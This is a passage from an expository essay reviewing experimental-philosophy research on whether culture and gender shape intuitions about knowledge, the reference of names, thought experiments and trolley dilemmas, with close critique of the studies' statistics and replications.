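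The paper also describes older people as less likely to deny knowledge on both questions, but its statistical tables show this only for the contrast question, where the odds of denying knowledge fall by about 1 per cent with each year of age. This adds up over a lifetime, but most of the older people in the study still denied that Paul knew. Men and women did not differ.

### Possibilities and stakes

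The replications of the Buick story provide little evidence about the zebra and nicotine stories, which are not Gettier cases. Nothing goes wrong with the character's evidence in these stories, and the question is whether the mere possibility of a painted mule or a dishonest tobacco company is enough to prevent the character from knowing. Sceptics have long argued that it is, since we can rarely rule out every way we might be deceived.

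Later research also found a cultural difference, but not the one reported in 2001. John Waterman, Chad Gonnerman and Joshua Alexander surveyed people in India, China and the United States. According to Machery and colleagues, the Indian participants were the least willing to attribute knowledge once a story drew attention to a possibility that would make the belief false. In the 2001 study, Rutgers students of South Asian descent were more willing than Western students to attribute knowledge in similar cases. The stories and samples differed, and the Indian participants in the later study came from Mechanical Turk, so the two findings don't strictly contradict each other, but the later one hardly replicates the earlier one. Some groups may worry more about remote possibilities than others, but researchers have not yet shown which ones.

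Many philosophers have also thought that whether someone knows something depends on how much is at stake. In the usual example, a man remembers that his bank is open on Saturdays, so he decides to come back then instead of queuing on Friday. If little depends on his being right, it seems natural to say he knows the bank will be open. If he will lose his house unless he pays in a cheque by Saturday, it may seem that he doesn't know and ought to check, though his evidence is the same.

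In 2015 Machery and colleagues wrote that almost nothing was known about whether the effect of stakes on judgements about knowledge varies across cultures. David Rose and an international team then tested this in the study of 3,530 people that Knobe cites, and found that raising the stakes made almost no difference to whether people said that someone knows. People who ignored the information about the stakes would give the same answers as people who noticed it and thought it irrelevant. This shared lack of effect is therefore weaker evidence of a common way of thinking about knowledge than a shared tendency to treat lucky true beliefs differently.

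## Judgements about what a name refers to

In 2004, some of the researchers from the 2001 Buick study reported a second cultural reversal, in judgements about what names refer to. Later studies have confirmed a difference, but it now looks smaller and harder to interpret.

### Gödel and Schmidt

Many people know only that the mathematician Kurt Gödel proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. In *Naming and Necessity*, Saul Kripke asked us to suppose that a man called Schmidt did the work, and that his friend Gödel got hold of the manuscript and received the credit. In that case, when someone who knows nothing else about Gödel uses his name, is she talking about Gödel or Schmidt?

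According to traditional description theories, speakers associate a description with each name, and the name refers to whoever fits it best. Only Schmidt fits "the man who proved the incompleteness of arithmetic", so a speaker who associates that description with "Gödel" is talking about Schmidt without realising it. According to Kripke's alternative, the causal-historical view, somebody gives a person a name, and each new speaker learns it from an earlier one. The name refers to the person at the start of this chain, even if everything speakers believe about him is false, so "Gödel" refers to Gödel.

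Kripke thought it was clear that we would be talking about Gödel. In *Semantics, cross-cultural style*, Machery, Mallon and colleagues (2004) say that almost all philosophers agree, including most of his opponents, and that some of these opponents developed more sophisticated description theories to allow for the case.

In another of Kripke's examples, nobody fits the description. Suppose the Bible's account of Jonah is based on a real man who was never inside a fish and did none of the other things in the story. On a simple description theory, "Jonah" would then refer to nobody. Kripke found it more natural to say that Jonah existed but the stories about him are false.

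### Students in New Jersey and Hong Kong

Based on the same psychological research as the Buick study, Machery and colleagues expected East Asians to care more about who fits the description. They expected Westerners, with their greater focus on causes, to care more about who is at the start of the chain.

The participants were 31 Western students at Rutgers and 41 Chinese students at the University of Hong Kong, an English-speaking university. Everyone read four stories in English, two like the Gödel case and two like the Jonah case. One was Kripke's story, with a character named John who knows Gödel only as the man who proved the theorem. In another, a Hong Kong schoolgirl named Ivy has heard only that Tsu Ch'ung Chih worked out the exact times of the solstices, when in fact he stole the discovery. After each of these two stories, participants chose whether the character was talking about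 the person who made the discovery or the person who stole it.

Each causal-historical answer scored one point, so scores on the two Gödel stories ran from 0 to 2. The American students averaged 1.13 and the Hong Kong students 0.63, so they chose the thief about 56 and 32 per cent of the time. The paper doesn't give counts for each story, but its test statistics for the original Gödel story match 18 of 31 American students (58 per cent) and 12 of 41 Hong Kong students (29 per cent) choosing the thief, a majority of the Americans but a minority of the Hong Kong students. The statistics for Ivy's story match 17 of 31 and 13 of 41, a smaller gap that is only just significant. An earlier pilot study with two other Gödel-type stories found a larger difference.

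The Jonah stories produced no significant difference, with average scores of 1.23 and 1.32. Machery and colleagues suggest that these stories may have been too long and complicated, or that people in both places thought it uncharitable to say that a speaker is talking about nobody. Either explanation could be right, but if Westerners generally gave more weight to causes, the Jonah stories should have produced a difference too. The study is therefore better evidence for a difference in judgements about Gödel cases than for the psychological theory behind the prediction.

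Even the Rutgers students often disagreed with Kripke. The average and spread of the American scores imply that 14 students chose the thief both times, 10 chose the true discoverer both times and only 7 gave one answer of each kind. Random guessing would have produced about twice as many mixed pairs. Machery and colleagues raise the possibility that one person might give different answers on different occasions, but most students seem to have had a settled way of answering, at least within one sitting.

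### Combining thirteen studies

*Intuitions About the Reference of Proper Names* (van Dongen, Colombo and colleagues, 2020) is a meta-analysis that statistically combines the results of 13 studies with 4,691 participants. Knobe's pooled figures of 56 and 45 per cent come from simply adding together all the answers in the same data.

| Stories | Western participants giving the causal-historical answer | East Asian participants |
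|---|---|---|
| The two Gödel stories in 2004 | 56% | 32% |
| Gödel stories with the original design, meta-analysis | 55% | 36% |
| All stories, meta-analysis | 58% | 50% |
| All stories, answers added together | 56% | 45% |

The last two rows differ because a meta-analysis weights each study separately, whereas Knobe counted every answer equally. He also writes that 48 per cent of the Western answers were descriptivist, which can't be right if 56 per cent were causal-historical. He uses the 56 per cent figure elsewhere in the same discussion, so 48 is probably a slip for 44.

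Van Dongen and colleagues also compared the two groups using only studies that tested both. For Gödel stories in the original design, they estimated that Western participants were 1.36 times as likely as East Asian participants to give the causal-historical answer. If 40 per cent of East Asians gave it, about 54 per cent of Westerners would. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio is 1.20 to 1.54, so chance is unlikely to explain the average difference. They also checked for signs that researchers had suppressed negative results and found none.

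Results also varied a lot from study to study. The prediction interval, which estimates where the next study's result is likely to fall, runs from 1.03 to 1.80, so a new study could find almost no difference or a very large one. Van Dongen and colleagues use this to explain why a team led by Florian Cova, which included several of them, failed to replicate the original result with 181 participants. For all stories together, the ratio falls to 1.18, and the prediction interval includes a small difference in the opposite direction.

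They report no cultural difference on stories other than Gödel cases. They print the ratio as 0.08, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.20, but a ratio of two percentages can't be negative, so these figures must be logarithms. Converting them back gives a ratio of about 1.08, with an interval from 0.96 to 1.22. This result fits Knobe's finding that the gap varies between stories and sometimes reverses.

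He suggests that people in different cultures may be responding to something in the Gödel story unrelated to names, such as who deserves credit for a discovery. Some evidence supports this idea. In one variation, the man takes the credit to help the true discoverer, and van Dongen and colleagues found that this change predicted answers in both groups. Neither theory of names gives any reason why his motive should matter.

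### Objections to the question

Many critics think that participants may have judged whom the speaker had in mind rather than whom the name refers to. In an example of Kripke's, two people see Smith in the distance and mistake him for Jones, and one says that Jones is raking the leaves. The speaker has Smith in mind, but the name "Jones" still refers to Jones. Likewise, John may have in mind whoever proved the theorem, even if "Gödel" refers to the thief. A participant who says that John is "talking about" Schmidt might only mean that John has Schmidt in mind, and could still agree with Kripke about the name.

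Justin Sytsma and Jonathan Livengood pointed out that the original question leaves it unclear whether participants should take the point of view of John, who doesn't know about the theft, or of the narrator, who does. They proposed asking participants whom they, knowing the whole story, would take John to be talking about. Van Dongen and colleagues reported that in the studies using this clearer question, 66 per cent of Western and 39 per cent of East Asian participants gave the causal-historical answer. Only three of the six versions were tested on both groups, and for those the ratio was 1.31, close to the figure for the original question. So confusion about point of view doesn't explain the cultural difference. But the clearer question still doesn't fully separate what John means from what the name refers to, because "talking about" can describe either.

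Another objection is that the Hong Kong students had read the stories in English. Lam (2010), in *Are Cantonese-speakers really descriptivists?*, gave stories to Cantonese speakers in Cantonese and to English speakers in English, and did not find the difference that Machery and colleagues had reported. But Lam had also changed the stories. Machery, Deutsch and colleagues (2010), in *Semantic intuitions*, replied with a Gödel story in Chinese and found the difference again. Sytsma and others also found it with Japanese speakers, in a study of 621 people.

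These translations created a new difficulty because Chinese and Japanese have no word equivalent to "the", so answers such as "the person who discovered the theorem" become bare noun phrases with several possible meanings. Yu Izumi and colleagues tested less ambiguous wordings on 1,283 people in Japan, and their results suggested that Japanese speakers may not differ from English speakers. In the meta-analysis, one of these changes, adding the Japanese demonstrative *sono* ("that"), predicted how East Asian participants answered.

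Van Dongen and colleagues also tested whether the language of the story predicted the answers. They found no significant effect of language, but some of the stories Lam used did have significant effects. This suggests that Lam's result had more to do with the stories than with Cantonese, but the analysis had too many predictors and too few studies to settle the matter.

Michael Devitt and others object to asking people about reference, because speakers can use names without knowing how names work, much as they can speak grammatically without knowing the rules of grammar. Devitt and Porot (2018), in *The Reference of Proper Names*, therefore used elicited production, in which participants respond in their own words and researchers look at how they use the name. Someone who writes that Gödel stole the proof is using "Gödel" for the thief, but on a traditional description theory she should be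 using it for Schmidt, who stole nothing. Devitt and Porot conclude that their results count "decisively" against such theories.

Their finding supports Kripke's view, but it doesn't rule out a real cultural difference. People in Hong Kong might use names the same way Americans do but answer the survey question differently. The difference would then be in how they think about names or understand the question, rather than in what their names refer to. To find out, researchers would have to compare how the two groups use names as well as how they answer.

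The causal-historical answer also has a problem, because a description theorist could give it too. John may think of Gödel as the man famous for proving the theorem, and the thief fits that description. Kripke worried that descriptions of this kind are circular, because we can't say who is famous for the proof without first knowing whom people are referring to when they credit "Gödel" with it. Philosophers are still debating the point. *Social facts, circularity and causal-historical connections in experimental semantics* (D'Agruma, 2024) criticises a recent attempt by Ding and Liu to show that the descriptions in the test make its results hard to interpret.

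### Disagreement within cultures

The difference over Gödel stories is among the best supported in this literature, because researchers have found it repeatedly, with more than one wording and in several languages. Even Knobe accepts that it is real. But what needs explaining depends on its size. If 58 per cent of Americans and 29 per cent of people in Hong Kong gave the causal-historical answer, it would be natural to look for a cultural difference in how people think about names. If the figures are 56 and 45 per cent, most of the disagreement is within each group, and culture explains little of it.

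This is still a problem for philosophers who treat Kripke's verdict as obvious. If the causal-historical answer is always the only right one, 44 per cent of the Western answers are wrong. Knobe finds it implausible that so many native speakers could be mistaken about such a basic feature of their own language, and takes this as some evidence that there is no single right answer. Alternatively, the survey may not measure reference very well. None of the studies in the meta-analysis provided evidence that its question was a valid and reliable measure, and van Dongen and colleagues conclude that these stories are less reliable tools than philosophers have assumed.

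### Arguments that depend on a theory of reference

Philosophers also use theories of reference in arguments about other subjects. Suppose neuroscientists show that nothing in the brain does what people ordinarily think beliefs do. On a description theory, the word "belief" might then refer to nothing, and there would be no beliefs. On a causal-historical theory, it might still refer to whatever states people first used it for, and people would be wrong about what those states are like. Philosophers have made similar arguments about whether races exist.

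In *Against Arguments from Reference* (2009), Ron Mallon, Machery, Nichols and Stich contend that philosophers should give up arguments that depend on a correct theory of reference. Philosophers choose between such theories by consulting their judgements about cases. If those judgements vary, a philosopher might say that words refer in different ways for different people. But then one person could truly say that there are beliefs while another truly denied it, without really disagreeing. We would have to find out how each person's words refer before we could assess the argument, and knowing someone's culture would not be enough, because people in the same culture differ too.

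Knobe suggests that disagreement within a culture might support the same conclusion, though he doesn't claim to have shown this. If he is right, the argument could hold even if cultures turned out to differ very little.

One reply is that philosophers don't need the Gödel case to reject description theories. Stanley (2008), in *What Kripke Should have Said*, points out that the 2004 study challenges only one of Kripke's many arguments, and doubts that it has much wider significance. Kripke also argued, for example, that Gödel might never have studied mathematics. We can use his name to describe that possibility, even though he would not have proved the theorem. Someone could accept this argument without having a firm view about Schmidt.

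Stanley is right that description theories could be false even if the Gödel case provided no evidence. But the arguments that Mallon and colleagues criticise usually need more than the falsity of description theories. To show that beliefs exist even if common sense is badly wrong about them, a philosopher needs a positive account of how the word "belief" refers. The studies in the meta-analysis tested the names of individual people, and Machery and colleagues had said in 2004 that other kinds of words still needed testing. People's agreement or disagreement about "Gödel" might not extend to words such as "belief" or "race".

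## Gender differences and their failed replications

Studies that compare cultures often compare languages as well, which makes their results hard to interpret. Comparing men and women in the same lecture hall avoids that problem. In *Gender and Philosophical Intuition*, Buckwalter and Stich (2010) reported that North American men and women with little or no training in philosophy respond differently to 13 kinds of philosophical case. They also suggested that such differences might help explain why women hold about a fifth of the posts in leading American philosophy departments.

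### Where the differences came from

Their interest began with a Gettier study that Starmans and Friedman had run at the University of Waterloo in Canada. In one story, Peter leaves his watch on a table and takes a shower. A burglar steals the watch and puts a cheap plastic one in its place. Peter still believes, correctly but only by luck, that there is a watch on the table. 71 per cent of women and 41 per cent of men said he really knows it. For a second story, with a female character, the figures were 75 and 36 per cent.

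Buckwalter and Stich then asked other researchers for data. Several had recorded their participants' gender but never analysed it, and they agreed to run the analysis. Geoffrey Holtzman had asked people to imagine a computer that predicts everything that has ever happened from the laws of physics and the state of the universe at the Big Bang. In that case, 63 per cent of women and 35 per cent of men said that a person is free to choose whether to murder someone. Women were less likely than men to say that a robot with an electronic copy of a human brain could love (62 against 79 per cent). Fiery Cushman found a smaller difference in responses to Thomson's story, in which a woman wakes up plugged into a famous violinist who will die unless she stays connected for nine months. Men were slightly more willing to let her unplug herself.

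Buckwalter also reanalysed one of his own earlier studies, and he and Stich ran new surveys on Mechanical Turk. They reported gender differences in four of the new cases:

- In the brain in a vat story, George insists that he is not a disembodied brain in a virtual world. Women agreed more strongly that he knows this.
- Twin Earth has a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. Women were more inclined to say that people there mean something different by "water".
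- In the Chinese Room, a woman who speaks only English answers notes in Chinese by following a manual. Men were more inclined to say that the system made up of her and the manual understands Chinese.
- In the Plank of Carneades, a drowning sailor saves himself by pushing another off a plank. Women blamed him more.

Among cases with a simple comparison between women and men, the gaps ranged from 0.25 standard deviations, for a story about a police chief who could stop a riot by framing his brother, to 0.81, for the brain-in-a-vat case. Other cases showed no difference, including six of the nine in Holtzman's study. Buckwalter and Stich acknowledged this and said that nobody could yet predict where a difference would appear.

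### How searching for gaps produces false positives

Suppose a researcher compares men and women on 20 questions, and the two groups do not really differ on any of them. With the usual significance threshold of 0.05, each comparison has a 95 per cent chance of showing no significant difference. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that all 20 do so is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent, so the chance of at least one false positive is about 64 per cent. If the researcher reports only a significant result, readers cannot tell that it was one of 20 comparisons.

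One remedy is a stricter threshold. The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of comparisons, so with 20 of them a result must have a p-value below 0.0025. The similar Šidák correction for *m* comparisons sets the threshold at 1 − 0.95^(1/*m*). Either correction requires knowing how many comparisons the researchers made.

Adleberg, Thompson and Nahmias (2014), in *Do men and women have different philosophical intuitions?*, objected that nobody knows how many comparisons were tested in the data that colleagues supplied. Colleagues who had found a gender difference also had more reason to reply. The number is known for Holtzman's study, which tested nine cases. After a correction for nine comparisons, his results on free will and on whether science alone could teach someone the taste of apples remain significant, but his result on robots does not.

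Buckwalter and Stich's Mechanical Turk surveys had 1,836 participants in total, but the four published cases account for only 384. In a Brains Blog post, *Do Women Have Different Philosophical Intuitions than Men?*, Adleberg and colleagues estimate that Buckwalter and Stich ran 15 to 20 studies and reported four.

Even so, if there were 19 surveys and no real differences, chance alone would produce four or more significant results only about 1 per cent of the time. But if the brain in a vat difference is real, the chance of at least three false positives among the other 18 surveys is about 6 per cent, which is not so remarkable. Those three results also have p-values between about 0.03 and 0.04, only just below the threshold. These figures are rough because Buckwalter and Stich do not say how many people they excluded, so there may have been fewer surveys.

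### Repeating the surveys

New data are a better test than guesses about unpublished results. In *On Gender and Philosophical Intuition*, Seyedsayamdost (2013) repeated the four Mechanical Turk cases on the same website and on SurveyMonkey, another online survey service. He also repeated Holtzman's three. Adleberg and colleagues gave 294 students in a critical thinking course at Georgia State University seven stories each from a set of 14. These students resemble people who take a first philosophy course more closely than Mechanical Turk workers do.

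Each pair of figures in the table gives the women's result first. Where Seyedsayamdost has two pairs, the first comes from Mechanical Turk and the second from SurveyMonkey.

| Case | Original | Seyedsayamdost | Adleberg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peter really knows there is a watch | 71%, 41% | Used other stories | 57%, 44% |
| Free to choose in a deterministic universe | 63%, 35% | 45%, 35% | 36%, 35% |
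| Robot could love | 62%, 79% | No significant difference | 52%, 48% |
| George knows he is not a brain in a vat (1–7) | 6.72, 5.62 | 5.86, 5.25; 5.61, 5.78 | 5.22, 4.17 |
| Twin Earth: "water" means the same (1–7) | 4.49, 5.63 | 5.46, 5.22; 5.22, 5.88 | 5.31, 5.04 |
| Chinese Room understands (1–7) | 3.25, 4.13 | 3.31, 3.31; 3.82, 3.66 | 3.98, 3.54 |
| Sailor is blameworthy (1–7) | 5.64, 4.95 | 5.51, 5.20; 5.62, 5.85 | 4.94, 4.89 |
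| Unplugging the violinist is acceptable (1–7) | 3.86, 4.32 | Not tested | 3.99, 4.01 |

Most of the original gaps shrank, and several changed direction. Adleberg and colleagues conclude that they replicated none of the differences.

But their study could easily have missed modest differences. With their corrected threshold, it had at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting only gaps of about two thirds of a standard deviation or more. Of the effect sizes Buckwalter and Stich give, only the one for the brain in a vat is that large. For the watch story, the 13-point gap at Georgia State has a 95 per cent interval from about 4 points in the opposite direction to 30 points in the original direction, so it is compatible both with no difference and with one as large as the first study found. The evidence against the original results is that the two replications, taken together, show no consistent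 direction on most of the stories.

In the brain-in-a-vat story, by contrast, the gender gap at Georgia State was half a standard deviation, with a p-value of 0.003. Adleberg and colleagues did not count this as significant because they had analysed 23 responses to their 14 stories and so required a p-value below about 0.002. If they had corrected for 14 comparisons, the threshold would have been 0.0037 and the result would have passed. Such a strict correction is also debatable here, since an earlier study had already predicted the gap and its direction.

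Seyedsayamdost's results are mixed. On Mechanical Turk, he found a gap between men and women of about 0.3 standard deviations, which became significant only when he excluded people who had seen the story before. He found no gap on SurveyMonkey. Among Mechanical Turk workers who had taken one to three philosophy courses, the gap was again about 0.3. The average gap across these three samples and the one from Georgia State, weighted by sample size, is about 0.3. The philosopher Keith DeRose later found the difference again with 720 people. There is therefore probably a modest difference in degree, with both men and women leaning towards saying that George knows.

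The Gettier result looks much weaker. Friedman told Seyedsayamdost that his team could not replicate it and that the original sample may have been unusual. Seyedsayamdost tested the Buick story and found a barely significant difference in London classrooms but none in two online samples. In the 2013 version of their paper, Buckwalter and Stich described a "bewildering pattern" in their own follow-up studies, with differences for some stories and groups but not others. Turri combined more than 30 experiments on knowledge, with 4,967 participants, and found that 67 per cent of women and 62.8 per cent of men attributed knowledge. The difference was statistically significant but small, and the 24-site Gettier study found no gender difference.

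### The filtering hypothesis

Buckwalter and Stich thought that gender differences in intuitions could lead women to leave philosophy. Suppose a teacher says it is obvious that Peter does not know there is a watch on the table. A student who thinks he does know may hear no argument against her view, because philosophers tend to treat the verdict as a starting point. She may feel confused or bored, or decide she is no good at philosophy, and not take another course. If women's intuitions clash with their teachers' more often than men's do, more women than men will leave, and the effect will grow with each course.

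At Rutgers, women made up 46 per cent of enrolments in introductory philosophy courses, 40 per cent at the next level, 37 and 29 per cent at the two levels after that, and 26 per cent in graduate courses. Buckwalter and Stich note that this pattern fits their hypothesis but does not favour it over others. Molly Paxton and colleagues collected data from more than 50 American colleges and found that the largest drop comes between introductory courses and the choice of a major, with no significant drop afterwards. This fits gradual filtering less well, unless nearly all the filtering happens in introductory courses.

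The hypothesis had a problem even before the replications. In the published version of *Gender and Philosophical Intuition*, Buckwalter and Stich report that most of the colleagues they consulted thought women's answers about free will, Twin Earth and the brain in a vat were closer than men's to the prevailing view among philosophers. If so, these cases should discourage men. Buckwalter and Stich reply that nobody has good data on which answers philosophy teachers present as correct, but they admit that this also weakens their own claim that it is women's answers that clash with what is taught.

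The replications make the problem worse, because the one gender difference that has held up fairly well, in responses to the brain-in-a-vat case, is one of those where women's intuitions seem to be closer than men's to those of philosophers.

The size of a gap matters too. If a class had equal numbers of men and women, and disagreeing with the teacher about a Gettier case halved a student's chance of continuing, women would make up about 45 per cent of those who continued on the figures from the original watch study, and about 49 per cent on Turri's. At Georgia State, women are 55 per cent of introductory students but only 33 per cent of philosophy majors. Small differences on many cases could add up, but only if most of them went in the same direction.

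Buckwalter and Stich also offer a version of the hypothesis that does not require women and men to have different intuitions. According to research they cite by the psychologist Carol Dweck and her colleagues, people who think of ability as a fixed gift are more likely to lose motivation when something confuses them, and more girls and women than boys and men think of ability this way. If so, intuitions that clash with the teacher's could discourage more women than men, even if men had them just as often.

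A survey of more than 700 introductory students at Georgia State provides some evidence against this. Women were less likely than men to think their opinions differed from their classmates', and students who thought theirs differed were more likely to say they would continue. But disagreeing with classmates is not the same as hearing from a teacher that one's answer is obviously wrong, so the survey does not rule the idea out.

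Several other explanations remain, and Buckwalter and Stich never claimed that intuitions were the only or main cause. People may undervalue women's work, or women may avoid a field where they expect others to stereotype them. In the Georgia State survey, women were less likely than men to think philosophy relevant to their lives or useful for getting a job. Paxton and colleagues also found that departments with more women on the faculty had more female majors, though this correlation does not show that the teachers' gender was the cause. In a comment on the blog post, Buckwalter welcomed the new work and accepted that it might cast doubt on how widespread the gender differences in intuitions are.

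### Moral dilemmas

Adleberg and colleagues also searched the literature, including more than 200 papers on experimental philosophy. Few reported testing for gender differences, and most of those that did found none. The differences they found were mostly in moral judgements. In a study of 336 people by Tania Lombrozo, for instance, men gave more weight to outcomes than women did in three of five dilemmas, but not in trolley cases.

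The strongest evidence of a gender difference comes from dilemmas in which someone can prevent a greater harm by causing a lesser one, such as killing one person to save several. *Gender Differences in Responses to Moral Dilemmas* (Friesdorf, Conway and Gawronski, 2015) reanalysed 40 studies with 6,100 participants and found that men were more willing than women to accept the harm, by 0.52 standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen man would be more accepting than a randomly chosen woman about 64 per cent of the time.

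This could mean that men care more about saving lives or that women are more averse to causing harm. To separate these explanations, Friesdorf and colleagues used process dissociation, which compares ordinary dilemmas with versions in which the harm would not produce the better outcome. Let *U* be the probability that a person decides by outcomes, and *D* the probability that they reject the harm when they do not decide by outcomes. In the modified versions, both considerations count against the harm, so the person rejects it with probability *U* + (1 − *U*)*D*. In the ordinary dilemmas, concern for outcomes favours the harm, so the person rejects it with probability (1 − *U*)*D*. Subtracting the second probability from the first gives *U*, and substituting *U* into either expression gives *D*.

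For example, someone who rejects the harm in 80 per cent of the modified versions and 50 per cent of the ordinary dilemmas has a *U* of 0.30 and a *D* of about 0.71. Someone with rates of 65 and 35 per cent has the same *U* but a *D* of 0.50. These two people care equally about outcomes but differ in how strongly they object to causing harm.

Friesdorf and colleagues found a similar contrast between women and men. Women scored 0.57 standard deviations higher on aversion to harm, while men scored only 0.10 higher on concern for outcomes. However, causing harm in these dilemmas nearly always requires acting, so a person who dislikes acting will look averse to harm. Armstrong, Friesdorf and Conway used a model that separates aversion to harm from reluctance to act in *Clarifying Gender Differences in Moral Dilemma Judgments* (2019), and concluded that both contribute to the gender difference.

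A large study by Banerjee and colleagues (2010) reported that moral judgements are robust across gender. Visitors to a website judged 145 scenarios, and gender sometimes made a statistically significant difference, but the effects were extremely small. This does not necessarily contradict the 2015 reanalysis, which used less varied dilemmas. Averaging a person's answers to several similar dilemmas also removes much of the noise, so a consistent tendency looks larger in standard deviations than it would in a single case. Gender could therefore have a moderate effect on people's responses to a whole set of dilemmas but poorly predict their answer to any one of them.

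*Sex differences in moral judgements across 67 countries* (Atari, Lai and Dehghani, 2020) had far more participants, 336,691 in its first study, but used a questionnaire about moral concerns rather than cases. Women scored consistently higher than men on care, fairness and purity. Differences in loyalty and authority were negligible on average and varied between countries. The gender differences tended to be larger in individualist and gender-equal societies, so results from North America may overstate how much men and women differ elsewhere. People can also care more about preventing suffering and still reach the same verdict about a particular case, because harming one person and letting several others die both involve suffering.

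## Sacrificing one person to save several, across countries and classes

Men are more willing than women to accept one person's death to save several others. Researchers have also compared this kind of judgement across countries, mostly with three versions of the trolley problem. They have surveyed far more people about it than about knowledge or names.

### Level and order

In Thomson's switch version, a bystander can divert a runaway trolley from five people onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the loop version, the side track curves back towards the five, so diverting the trolley saves them only because it hits the one person and stops. In the footbridge version, the bystander can save the five only by pushing a large person off a bridge into the trolley's path.

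In the switch version, the one death is a side effect of saving the five, who would survive even if the side track were empty. In the footbridge version, the death is the means of saving them, and the bystander has to push the victim with his own strength. The loop version involves no pushing, but people find it hard to decide whether the death is a means or a side effect.

Countries can differ in how many people accept each sacrifice (the level) and in which sacrifices people accept more often than others (the order). If acceptance of the switch, loop and footbridge sacrifices is 90, 80 and 60 per cent in one country and 60, 45 and 20 per cent in another, the order is the same, but a majority accepts each sacrifice in the first country and only the switch in the second. A shared order suggests that people in both countries see a morally relevant difference between the cases. But a philosopher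 who uses the footbridge case to refute a theory needs people to agree that pushing the man is wrong, and in this example most people in the first country accept pushing him.

### Forty-two countries

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, analysed answers from 70,000 people who had used a public website, available in ten languages, to judge what a man standing near the tracks should do in each of the three versions. In every country, support for the sacrifice was highest in the switch version, lower in the loop version and lowest in the footbridge version, with averages over the 42 countries of 81, 72 and 51 per cent.

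Many Labs 2, a project in which laboratories around the world repeated the same psychology experiments, had already found a similar pattern across 19 countries. In 17 of them, more people accepted the sacrifice in the switch version than in the loop version, although the difference was significant in only 11. The other two countries had small samples and no significant difference.

A country can show the standard order even if most of its people give the same answer to both versions. In a country with the average figures, at least 30 per cent of people must accept the sacrifice in the switch version and reject it in the footbridge version. If nobody does the reverse, the other 70 per cent give the same answer to both.

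Willingness to sacrifice one person varied a lot between countries, especially in the footbridge version. The average for that version is 51 per cent, so very likely most people in some countries favour pushing the man and most people in others oppose it. Americans were much more willing than people in China or Japan to sacrifice one person. But the United States is near the top of the Western countries, and China and Japan are near the bottom of the Eastern ones, so researchers who compare only these countries will overestimate the difference between East and West.

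The participants were not typical of their countries. Of the roughly 20,000 who filled in an optional questionnaire, 75 per cent were men, 75 per cent were under 32 and 73 per cent had a college education. Because men accept these sacrifices more readily than women, acceptance in the general population is probably lower than these results suggest. The comparison between countries may also be off if the website attracted different sorts of people in different countries. Sampling is a less likely explanation for the order of the three versions, because the same people judged all three.

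### Personal force and killing as a means

The switch and footbridge versions differ in whether the death is a means and whether the bystander uses personal force, so the shared order doesn't show which of these matters. Joshua Greene and colleagues separated the two in a 2009 study of Americans and found that people objected more when the sacrifice required personal force, as in pushing a man rather than opening a trapdoor under him with a switch. Personal force made more difference when the death was a means than when it was a side effect.

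In *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (2022), Bago, Kovacs and colleagues repeated these experiments in 45 countries, which they sorted into Eastern, Southern and Western groups. Participants rated how acceptable a sacrifice was on a scale from 1 to 9. The table gives the results for the trolley stories. The last two columns contain Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the data are if force and means interact as Greene found than if they do not. Bago and colleagues called the evidence strong only when the factor was above 10.

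| Group of countries | Drop in rating when the sacrifice requires force | Bayes factor for the interaction | Including people who knew such dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern | 0.85 | 0.6 | 2.9 |
| Southern | 1.10 | 9.4 | About 3 million |
| Western | 0.59 | About 150 billion | About 10³⁰ |

Personal force lowered the ratings in all three groups, at least as much in the East and South as in the West. In an exploratory analysis, people in all three groups also objected more when the death was a means of saving the others. It remains uncertain whether the two factors strengthen each other outside the West.

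The Eastern result is inconclusive partly because few people were left in the analysis. Bago and colleagues recruited 27,502 participants but excluded 81 per cent from the main analysis, most often because they already knew about moral dilemmas of this kind. The researchers had planned for 1,800 people per group in the interaction experiment, but the trolley analysis had only 323 in the Eastern group and 690 in the Southern one. When they included everyone, they found strong evidence for the interaction in the East too.

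Another story, about a speedboat and people drowning at sea, produced the interaction only in the Western group, with or without the exclusions. The interaction may be weaker elsewhere, or the story, originally written for Americans, may have worked less well in other cultures. Nineteen per cent of Eastern participants said the dilemmas were confusing, compared with 9 per cent of Western participants.

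### Chinese participants and the switch

The best-known report that Chinese people judge the switch version differently comes from Henrik Ahlenius and Torbjörn Tännsjö, who surveyed about 1,000 people in each of China, Russia and the United States in 2012. *Cultural differences in responses to real-life and hypothetical trolley problems* (Gold, Colman and Pulford, 2014) reports that 81 per cent of American, 63 per cent of Russian and 52 per cent of Chinese participants in that survey agreed with flipping the switch.

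The wording of the question also differed between countries. Americans and Russians said whether the bystander "should" flip the switch, while Chinese participants said whether it was "morally permissible". This makes the figures hard to interpret, but it may not explain the gap. People usually agree more readily that an act is permissible than that someone should do it, so the Chinese wording ought to have produced more agreement, not less.

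A smaller study in 2016 found that Russians accept sacrifice less than English speakers do. Awad and colleagues say the larger 2012 survey does not show this difference, but its 18-point gap between samples of 1,000 is far too large to be due to chance. Awad and colleagues may have been referring to the other two versions.

Other researchers found no difference. A team led by Adam Moore asked Chinese and American participants to rate how morally acceptable it was to sacrifice one person in 24 stories, and the two groups' ratings did not differ significantly. John Mikhail also found no difference when he asked Chinese immigrants to the United States whether turning the trolley was permissible.

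Gold and colleagues suspected that culture affects what people do more than what they judge to be right. In their first experiment, at the University of Leicester in England, participants watched a ball roll across a screen towards photographs of five Ugandan orphans, who were each due to receive a meal paid for by the researchers. If the ball reached them, all five would lose the meal. Participants had 11 seconds to click a switch that would send the ball towards a single child instead. The meals were real, and the researchers took them away according to the participants' decisions.

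In a second experiment, other participants read about the same situation, as well as the usual runaway train and a game show in which contestants could lose £100, and said whether they would act. This time the Chinese participants read everything in Chinese.

| Situation | British participants who acted or said they would | Chinese participants |
|---|---|---|
| Real meals | 80% | 49% |
| Imagined meals | 91% | 73% |
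| Train | 76% | 64% |
| Game show | 64% | 33% |

The first experiment was in English, but a comparison group of foreign students who were neither Chinese nor native English speakers clicked the switch 69 per cent of the time. That is close to the British figure, so being abroad and working in a second language probably doesn't explain the Chinese result.

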